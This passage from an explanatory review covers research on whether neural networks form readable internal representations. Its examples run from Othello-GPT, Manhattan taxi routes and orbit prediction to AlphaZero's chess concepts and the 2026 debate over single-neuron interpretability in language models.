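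Nanda and colleagues got equally good results by adding a single "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer, which left 0.10 errors. They could also erase a disc. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello. The models learned very similar features of the board, so the result doesn't depend on one network.

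Othello-GPT therefore has a world model in a fairly demanding sense, because it represents the current board and its predictions depend on that representation, though perhaps not entirely. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the right moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions at that stage, so the network probably combines it with simpler methods that work when few squares are empty.

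### Many local rules

Othello-GPT's neurons seem to rely on many small rules to work out the state of the board. The model can't update the board after every move, as a person following a game would, because it has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule, which earlier researchers had found in a single neuron. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network towards labelling B4, C4 and D4 "yours", meaning the opponent's. The rule is often right, but it ignores the discs' colours. If B4 already belonged to the opponent and C4 didn't, the move traps nothing in that row and C4 stays "mine". Other parts of the network then have to correct the mistake.

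Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree to predict its activation from the board, using at most four questions in a row, such as whether E2 is "mine". In one of the later layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced rule-like neurons with their trees' outputs, but it got much worse when they removed those neurons.

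A more specific test gave less clear results. A line in any direction can make a move legal, so Singh and colleagues switched off only the neurons whose trees matched one particular line. The move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 when that line made it legal, and by 0.031 when a different line did. The trees had identified real causes of the model's predictions, but the neurons also had other functions, and other mechanisms kept the move's probability up.

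A network can therefore represent the state of its world correctly without containing a compact version of the rules. We can write the rule for flipping discs in one sentence that applies anywhere on the board, but the network's rule about A4 applies only to A4.

### Taxi directions without a street map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan between the start and end points of real taxi rides. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east. The transformers received only these routes, not the true map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

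The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest possible route between new pairs of places 97% of the time. Almost every turn it predicted was legal, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argue that a test that checks one step at a time is too easy to pass. In a hypothetical game, players drop discs into a frame with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and every column is a legal choice until it is full. A program that chose columns at random, with no information about the board, would make a legal choice in more than 99% of positions. The researchers therefore introduced two tests that check several steps ahead.

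The compression test gives the network two routes to the same intersection, such as north then east and east then north. If the destination is also the same, the same continuations are possible, so the network should allow the same ones after both routes. The distinction test gives the network two different situations and checks whether it finds the continuations that are possible in one but not in the other.

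They also added detours. At each step, with some probability, they replaced the network's chosen direction with another legal one, and the network then had to find a new route to the destination.

| Training routes | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
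| Random | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Even a 1% chance of a detour at each step cut the first network's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. The probe worked well on all three networks, so its results were little help in predicting this drop.

The researchers also tried to draw a map from the routes generated by the network trained on random routes, the best of the three. Some streets on the map were physically impossible, such as one labelled northwest that ran east, and others would have needed flyovers. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to true routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

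The network trained on shortest routes arguably has no usable street map. The one trained on random routes is harder to classify. Its implied map is inconsistent, but the network handled detours well, so it contains enough of the city's structure for that task. A world model can evidently be partial, and a claim that a network has one should specify what the model can be used for.

Training data made a similar difference in Othello. Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to two of Li and colleagues' networks. The one trained on random games did well and stayed near-perfect after detours. The one trained on championship games usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board. It also failed immediately when the researchers substituted unusual moves, probably because experts rarely play them. The strongest evidence for a world model in Othello therefore comes from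 networks trained on random games.

### Adapting to a new task

A student who understands a subject can usually learn something new about it from a few examples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested networks this way. For Othello, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned a network (continued its training) on 100 labelled examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and looked at how the network labelled positions it had not seen. If the network relied on the board, it should give the same label to two move lists that led to the same board, and should often give different labels to different boards.

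The transformer tended to treat different boards alike when they had the same legal moves. It scored 0.46 at telling such boards apart and 0.63 when the legal moves differed, where 1 is perfect. In another experiment, a network fine-tuned to output the whole board often got squares wrong, but the board it produced had the same legal moves as the real one.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes this pattern to training. Prediction errors directly reinforce only information that affects the next move. The network can still represent a square that doesn't affect that move, either because the square will help with later predictions or because the network uses the same machinery for squares that do affect it. These influences are less direct, so the network's representation of the board is weaker where different positions allow the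 same moves.

This is consistent with the earlier Othello results. The probes and edits show that the board is present in the network and affects the predicted moves, while the fine-tuning test shows what the network relies on when it has very few examples of a new task. Vafa and colleagues also found some benefit from learning Othello. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was 96% accurate at judging whether black or white had more discs, compared with 75% for one that had not.

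### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment concerns planets. In the 17th century, Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with this law and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in new orbits. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and had a program search for a short equation that fitted its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, all wrong. One was

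F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which doesn't mention distance at all. As a comparison, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. The same equation search recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times.

One objection is that the network could not have learned the planets' masses. A planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass has almost no effect on its orbit, although the force on it is proportional to that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance changed within a system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the equation was still wrong.

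This network predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning a law of gravity that it could apply to forces. It may still have learned something about orbits, since it's possible to continue an ellipse accurately without knowing why the planet follows it.

### Changing how the network learns

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the missing law partly to how the original study encoded positions. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two random words. A linear probe could recover only rough coordinates from the trained network's tokens. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly calculate distances, let alone forces.

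They made three changes in a simpler setting with one planet and a fixed sun. They gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, made small random changes to the past positions during training so that it learned to handle its own errors, and varied how many past positions it could use.

The last change matters because of the form of Newton's law. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

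If no force acted, the planet would repeat its last movement. Gravity accelerates it by an amount that depends only on its current position. A network that receives just two positions therefore has to compute something equivalent to the force, while one that receives a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

Linear probes found this pattern. The figures are the share of variance the probes explained:

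| Positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

Choices about training can therefore bring a network much closer to the physical law. But Liu and colleagues did not repeat the test the original network had failed, which was to adapt to forces and yield the right equation. They also used probes but did not edit the force inside the network, so they have not shown that the network uses the force to predict. Their sun always had the same mass, so the force depended only on position, which made the problem easier.

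The network with a hundred positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to small errors. A developer choosing on accuracy alone would pick it over the other network, even though it is further from Newton's law.

Liu and colleagues conclude that good prediction isn't enough for a world model, which should contain the mechanism that generates the data. Othello-GPT met a less strict standard, since it represents the board correctly but maintains it with piecemeal rules. The OECD's broader idea of a model allows different models of the same environment for different purposes, so it would cover the ellipse too. An ellipse describes an orbit correctly and is useful for predicting it, but it can't give the force on a planet.

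The distinction matters most to scientists who hope to discover new laws by studying trained networks. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) take the orbit study as a warning that interpretability research interprets the model and not the world. They argue that training itself has to encourage a network to learn real mechanisms. Liu and colleagues' results support this, but the researchers could restrict the network to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Scientists studying an unknown system would not know which restriction to impose or, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, which quantities to probe for.

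## AlphaZero: chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

Chess players have been naming the important features of a position for centuries, so researchers who study a chess network have a better idea of what to probe for. A network that plays better than any person may also contain concepts nobody has named. One team read familiar concepts, such as king safety, from the network of AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind. Another team extracted unfamiliar concepts from it and tried to teach them to world champions.

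### A model built from its own games

Older chess programs were more like MYCIN. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, a leading program of the time, evaluated a position. Stockfish added up weighted scores for features that people had chosen, such as material (the pieces each side has left), pawn structure and king safety.

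AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of chess, a grid format for the board and the moves, and a few practical settings such as a maximum game length. They gave it no human games, opening theory or piece values. Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an expected result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win).

Before each move, the program runs a search that uses both outputs. It applies the rules to play out possible continuations, favouring moves that have a high probability, have led to good values so far, or have had few tries. During training it ran 800 of these simulations per move. With invented numbers, one position contributes to training like this:

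1. The network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.
2. The search tries A 200 times, B 560 times and C 40 times, because B's continuations turn out better.
3. The program picks its move in proportion to those counts, so it plays B with a probability of 70%. It plays both sides until the game ends.
4. Gradient descent moves the network's probabilities towards 25%, 70% and 5%, and its value for the position towards the final result.

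The network gradually learns to predict the search's results, and a better network improves the next search. Starting from random weights, AlphaZero generated 44 million chess games in nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, and it trained only on these games. It then played a 100-game match against Stockfish, winning 28 games and drawing 72, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

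AlphaZero is a hybrid in the OECD's sense, because people wrote the rules and training produced the judgement. The same method produced strong players of Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but each game needed its own network. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

### Reading human concepts from the network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether the network had learned human chess concepts without seeing a human game. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007.

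The researchers used the parts of Stockfish's evaluation as concepts and programmed 116 more, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. For each concept, they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games. They repeated this for each of the network's 20 main layers and at many points in a million training steps, which showed where in the network and when in training the probes could detect each concept.

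Many concepts were hard to read until about 32,000 training steps. After that, accuracy typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. In a longer first version of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), from 64,000 steps onwards, probes at the tenth layer explained more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's total score. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network seems to look at least one move ahead before any search begins.

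The team then tried to predict the network's value output from human concepts. When they used only the difference in piece counts, the implied worth of each piece settled close to the values beginners learn after the network had trained for about 128,000 steps. Material began to matter at about 2,000 steps, while king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became important only from about 32,000.

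Before seeing the other results, Kramnik studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one from 16,000, which Kramnik thought evaluated material only crudely. He attributed the improvement from 32,000 to 64,000 steps mainly to king safety. This is one expert's opinion, but the order in which he saw the concepts appear matches the probe results.

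### Where the human concepts ran out

Probes could not detect some concepts at any layer, and a disproportionate number of these concerned pawns. Other concepts were detectable early in the network and then faded. For example, probes could detect imbalance, Stockfish's score for unequal combinations of pieces, in early layers but not in the last one. Imbalance also added almost nothing to predictions of AlphaZero's value output.

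A few of the mismatches had a clear cause. The team looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the probe's estimate was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, usually in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search plays them out first. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the remaining captures.

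The team also split the activations into recurring patterns without human labels. Most of the patterns in later layers remained unexplained. Those layers are closest to the choice of move, so the human concepts explained the network's earlier processing better than its final decision.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found the same pattern in a different network, a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. The lower scores may mean that the deeper representations are alien, as the researchers call them, or that the researchers used the wrong labels, as with the discs in Othello.

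### A concept as a direction

A probe can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) wanted to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, so in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* they started from AlphaZero's choices instead of human labels.

For a given position, they took the line of play that the search preferred and a line that it rated clearly worse. They assumed that some concept explained the preference, and that the network represented it as a direction in its activations, meaning a set of weights for adding the activations up. The total should then be higher along the preferred line than along the inferior one, at every step. Here is an invented case with three neurons:

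| Position | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move, preferred line | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| After one move, inferior line | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| After two moves, preferred line | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| After two moves, inferior line | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Only neuron 1 is higher on the preferred line both times, so a direction that uses neuron 1 alone meets the conditions. Mixtures of neurons would meet them too, but Schut and colleagues' program favours directions that involve few neurons, to keep anything irrelevant out of each concept. If a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the concept's value must instead be lower on the preferred line.

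One layer the researchers used has 16,384 activations, which means many directions can fit a single pair of lines by accident. To narrow the choice, they added other inferior lines that branched off one or more moves later. They also focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move, because a concept that separated those versions was unlikely to be elementary.

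### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Most of the candidates were still useless or familiar. Schut and colleagues first removed those that another network could not learn:

1. They collected positions in which the same direction separated the preferred line from an inferior one. They call these positions prototypes.
2. As a student, they took the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
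3. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes.
4. They tested it on the rest, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes improved the student on the concepts they illustrate as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training would have. The student was tested on prototypes held back from its training, which rules out simple memorisation.

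The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. Schut and colleagues ran both sets of games through the network and extracted the main patterns of activation from each. They tried to rebuild every candidate direction from each set of patterns, and kept a direction only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates and left about 17 of every 1,000 original ones.

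The filter is objective, but it measures novelty only indirectly. A plan could be rare in grandmasters' games because they know it but distrust it. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is hard to establish for a concept that hasn't been described in words.

### A queen sacrifice prepared by a detour

In one of the published puzzles, it is White's ninth move. The grandmaster who tried it put a bishop on e3, a natural move that brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 instead, and its main line continues like this:

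1. Black pushes a pawn from h7 to h6, attacking the bishop, and the bishop retreats to e3. The board is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that Black's pawn is on h6.
2. Black castles. White captures on d4 with a knight, a black pawn recaptures, and White's queen takes the pawn.
3. Black moves a knight to g4, which clears the way for a bishop to attack the queen.
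4. White leaves the queen where it is and takes the knight with a pawn. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop.

In the last two steps White gives up a queen, which players count as nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six. A player who sacrifices a queen normally expects an immediate return, but here White keeps bringing out pieces. The plan works only because Black's pawn is on h6, which weakens the shelter around Black's king enough to give White the better position. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be losing.

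Human players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. Surprisingly, a detour that seems to achieve nothing makes a sacrifice work several moves later.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round, and no two players had the same concepts. The players first solved puzzles unaided. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines, but with no explanation and no labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

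| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **All** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

All four grandmasters improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the study measures how well people can predict the model on new cases, much like the prediction test of faithfulness in the background section.

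The evidence is thin, though. Even if the players had learned nothing and each had been as likely to do better as worse, all four would have improved about one time in 16. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That error is too small to be consistent with their own counts. Thirteen whole-number changes with that average, eight of them positive and two negative, have a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain may still be real, but it is much less certain than the published error suggests.

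The study also had no control group. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random, which prevents a deliberate bias towards easier puzzles at the end, but with four per concept the difficulty could easily have differed by chance. The players had also practised this type of puzzle by the last round, and they might have learned only that the answer is rarely the natural move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that champions look for unobvious ideas anyway. That may be true of their normal analysis, but having just seen 12 or 16 surprising answers in a row could have made these players look for such ideas more than usual.

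Some of the grandmasters' improvement may have been general rather than specific to the concepts they studied. The experiment with student networks included a comparison that the human study lacked. Students that trained on one concept's prototypes also got better at random positions, so the prototypes taught something general as well as the concept. Comparing the grandmasters with a second group who studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions would show how much of their gain was general. Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study.

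### Using a concept and stating it

In another puzzle from the same concept as the queen sacrifice, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to give up a pawn directly in front of White's own king. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" but the pawn advance "not natural". They solved none of the concept's four puzzles at first and two afterwards.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term and preventive goals, often by moving pieces to better squares. They admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. Their description would fit many good chess moves, and it is hard to see how a player could use it to find the bishop's detour.

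They also tried to relate the concept to familiar ones by comparing its direction with those of human concepts. It was positively related to space (how much of the board a side controls) and to recapturing. This shows which known ideas tend to accompany the concept, but not how to recognise a position where it applies.

Teachability is a useful test of understanding because it doesn't depend on whether an explanation sounds convincing. A false story about AlphaZero's plans would not help anyone find its moves in new positions. But a learner can pass by picking up a pattern from examples, as the student networks did, without being able to describe it. The physicians who followed MYCIN's rules were in a similar situation, though they could state the rules they struggled to justify.

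If the grandmasters did learn these concepts, they gained some of AlphaZero's skill without a statement of what the network represents. Researchers could easily test such a statement by giving it to strong players who had never seen the puzzles and counting how many of AlphaZero's moves they found.

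## InceptionV1 and its successors: whether single neurons have readable meanings

Schut and colleagues represented each of AlphaZero's chess concepts as a weighted mixture of activations. A network would be easier to understand if people could read its neurons one at a time, as doctors could read the pneumonia model's curves. Much of the early research on this question used InceptionV1, an image classifier, and many researchers concluded that single neurons were often unreadable. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped produce the best-known evidence for that conclusion argued that the field had misread that evidence.

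Google researchers built InceptionV1 in 2014 and trained it on about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Given an image, it outputs a probability for each of 1,000 categories, such as sports car or Siamese cat. The network applies each neuron to a patch of the image at every position. Neurons in early layers respond to edges and colours, and later layers combine these into shapes and objects.

### Photographs, synthetic images and weights

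The simplest way to interpret a neuron is to run the network on many photographs and collect the ones that activate the neuron most. If almost all of them show boats, the neuron may detect boats, or it may detect water, which also appears in most photographs of boats.

Researchers can also make an image that strongly activates the neuron. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels in small steps to raise the neuron's activation, much as training adjusts the weights. If the finished image contains hulls but no waves, the neuron probably detects boats.

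The weights that connect a neuron to others provide further evidence of what it detects. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, argued that people can find meaningful algorithms by studying these connections. In one of their examples, a neuron has positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of its patch and from wheel detectors in the lower part, so it probably detects cars. They call a group of connected neurons like this a circuit.

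Synthetic images and photographs can both mislead researchers about what a neuron detects. By adding a small circuit to InceptionV1, researchers have made the synthetic image for each last-layer neuron show what a different neuron detects. Photographs chosen because they activate a neuron strongly leave out whatever activates it weakly. For simple features, researchers can control the input directly. In a 2020 article, researchers chose *curve detectors*, neurons that respond to curved lines, as a test case partly because artificial curves are easy to generate.

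### Cat faces and car fronts

Some neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, did not seem to have a single meaning. The most famous one responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. This neuron is easy to label "cat face or car front", but it makes the rest of the network harder to follow. A positive weight from it to a later neuron doesn't by itself show whether the later neuron uses it for cats, cars or both.

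*Zoom In* also described a puzzling circuit in which one layer had a clear car detector, but the next layer appeared to spread the car information across a set of neurons that mainly responded to dogs. The team concluded that the network was storing the information across neurons that had other functions, which they called superposition, and that later layers could recover it from their combined activity.

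The idea is that a network can store more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Suppose it has two activations and needs to represent three features:

| Feature present | Activation 1 | Activation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| Boat | −0.50 | −0.87 |

If we draw these pairs of numbers as arrows, they point in three directions 120° apart. The next layer computes a reading for each feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the feature's matching number and adding the results. When only a car is present, the reading is 1 for car and −0.5 for both cat and boat. Replacing negative readings with zero leaves only the reading for car.

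When a cat and a car appear together, the activations add up to 0.50 and 0.87. The readings for cat and car are both 0.5, half of what they should be. If all three features appear, the activations cancel out, as if the image contained none of them. Superposition therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together. If each of these appears independently in 1% of images, only about 1% of the images with any of them will have more than one. With more activations, the network can also use arrows that are closer to perpendicular, which interfere less.

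Someone who studied activation 1 by itself would find that it groups cars with boats. That grouping is arbitrary, because another training run could just as well have grouped cats with boats. For this reason, many researchers stopped interpreting single neurons and instead trained a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder (covered in the next section), to separate the overlapping features.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron with several meanings isn't proof of superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and only two features, and represents a cat as (0.71, 0.71) and a car as (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But this isn't superposition, because there are as many neurons as features, and the two vectors are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere.

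### "Already clean"

Nick Cammarata, a member of the *Zoom In* team who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, no longer believes that InceptionV1's neurons are arbitrary mixtures. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the original examples were errors. No later neuron uses the car information supposedly hidden in the dog neurons, so the circuit was not storing anything there. It was also the only such circuit the team showed, and Cammarata knows of no other published example. The cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

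Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the network's architecture, which made its later layers overflow, and the weak tools of the time, which made the result look worse. Designers have since found ways to help deep layers learn. When Cammarata retrained the network with these improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Retraining the original architecture still produced messy deep layers.

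Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions had broader meanings than those in the large ones. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. The small versions did not have more mixed neurons, though they should have if networks put unrelated features together when they run out of neurons.

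The retraining is Cammarata's best evidence because it changes the architecture and keeps the other likely causes fixed. But it depends on a judgement of what counts as easy to interpret, and the last layer of an image classifier may be easier to interpret than other layers because it feeds directly into 1,000 categories that people have already named. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found the opposite in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, where the directions in which activations vary most gave more complete and more readable explanations than single neurons did. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's claim about newer architectures, because AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1.

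### Poles and the 90% estimate

In many current language models, a neuron calculates two numbers and multiplies them to get its activation. One is a gate, which is close to zero when the neuron is inactive. The other can be positive or negative. If the gate is 3, for example, the activation is 6 when the other number is 2 and −6 when it is −2. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. An activation of −6 therefore has the opposite effect to an activation of 6, and different inputs usually cause it. Researchers call the positive and negative sides of a neuron its poles and often interpret them separately.

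Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, Anthropic researchers scored the median neuron in a small language model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

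Much of the difference comes from what counts as one meaning. Cammarata thinks that most neurons with apparently unrelated meanings developed through "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains new meanings during training that are related to those it already has. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who watched the training would see one meaning developing, while someone who saw only the finished neuron would see two unrelated triggers. The label "iy" would not help the second person predict that the neuron also responds to "do it yourself".

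The estimate also depends on whether weak activations count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges these problems and offers the 90% figure only as a rough guide.

### Three responses and three claims

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, includes three critical responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay makes the field look more advanced than it is. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the work on modular addition, found the essay interesting but did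 not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. The debate involves three claims:

- A neuron has a short label.
- The label is accurate enough to predict when the neuron will be active.
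- The labels together explain what the model does.

MYCIN's rules had clear meanings, but a reader couldn't tell from them why the program asked its questions in a particular order. Likewise, a language model's behaviour could remain unexplained even if its neurons were readable. Most of the technical evidence on these claims appeared in 2026.

### Does a neuron have one label?

Goodfire published a technical companion to Cammarata's essay in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model. As well as comparing the texts that activated a neuron, they traced which earlier parts of the network caused its strong activations and which later parts used them. They then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For instance, one neuron was mainly about Colorado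 but had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

A neuron may respond to inputs that seem unrelated, yet its effect on the model's output can reveal a single meaning. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that is active in questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description of the inputs that activate the neuron did not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

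That figure allows a neuron to contribute different concepts on different occasions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that this matters for weaker activations. The study compared neurons with the features of a second network trained to imitate a layer. Neurons were about as readable as those features when the test used only their strongest activations, but became noticeably less readable when it sampled the whole range of activations.

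Neurons also lacked some specific meanings that features had. For about 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the second network had a feature that responded most strongly to the phrase itself. Ordinary models had such a neuron for almost none of the phrases, though one model with many more neurons had one for about 20%.

There is fairly good evidence that most neurons in recent models have a main label that fits their strong activations, but a list of those labels would leave out many things the model represents.

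### Is the label accurate?

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. They then tested the descriptions in three ways:

1. A judge model read a description and decided whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
2. A model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations word by word. The researchers removed the neuron and put the predicted activations in its place. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
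3. An agent used the description to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

A vague label can easily pass the first test. A judge who knows only that a neuron concerns American states could separate passages about Colorado from random text, but could not tell whether the neuron responds to Utah. Replacing the neuron's activations is more demanding because the replacements must match when the neuron activates and how strongly. It also tests faithfulness directly, since a description that merely sounded plausible would not repair the model's predictions.

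However, the replacement test covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so strong activations are a sensible place to start. But in a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons, many weak influences could still add up.

### Do the labels explain behaviour?

For some narrow behaviours, a small number of neurons is enough. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, matches verbs to subjects. They worked as follows:

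1. They gave the model pairs of openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for "are" and "is".
2. For each neuron, they estimated how much its change between the two openings affected the model's preference for one verb over the other.
3. They kept the neurons with the largest effects and set all the others to their average activations.
4. They checked whether the model still preferred the right verb as strongly, and whether it lost the preference when they set only the selected neurons to their averages.

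About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons passed both checks almost perfectly, and circuits made from a sparse autoencoder's features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured those features partly because they used a layer's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. On questions about the capital of the state that contains a given city, Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from the city to the state, and they could change the model's answer by adjusting these groups.

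The researchers had chosen those tasks in advance. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched ten million ordinary prompts for groups of neurons that repeatedly mattered together in the same model. One group of six neurons makes words that start with a vowel more likely after "an". The model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" was "essential", but it became "crucial" when the six neurons were removed. Removing any one of them did almost nothing, because the others had the same effect.

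When the researchers switched off almost all the other neurons in the six layers, predictions after "an" barely changed. Of the 86,016 neurons, these six and four that are nearly always active made most of the contribution needed for those predictions. Thousands of other groups of neurons passed similar tests, including groups for closing brackets and for adding numbers.

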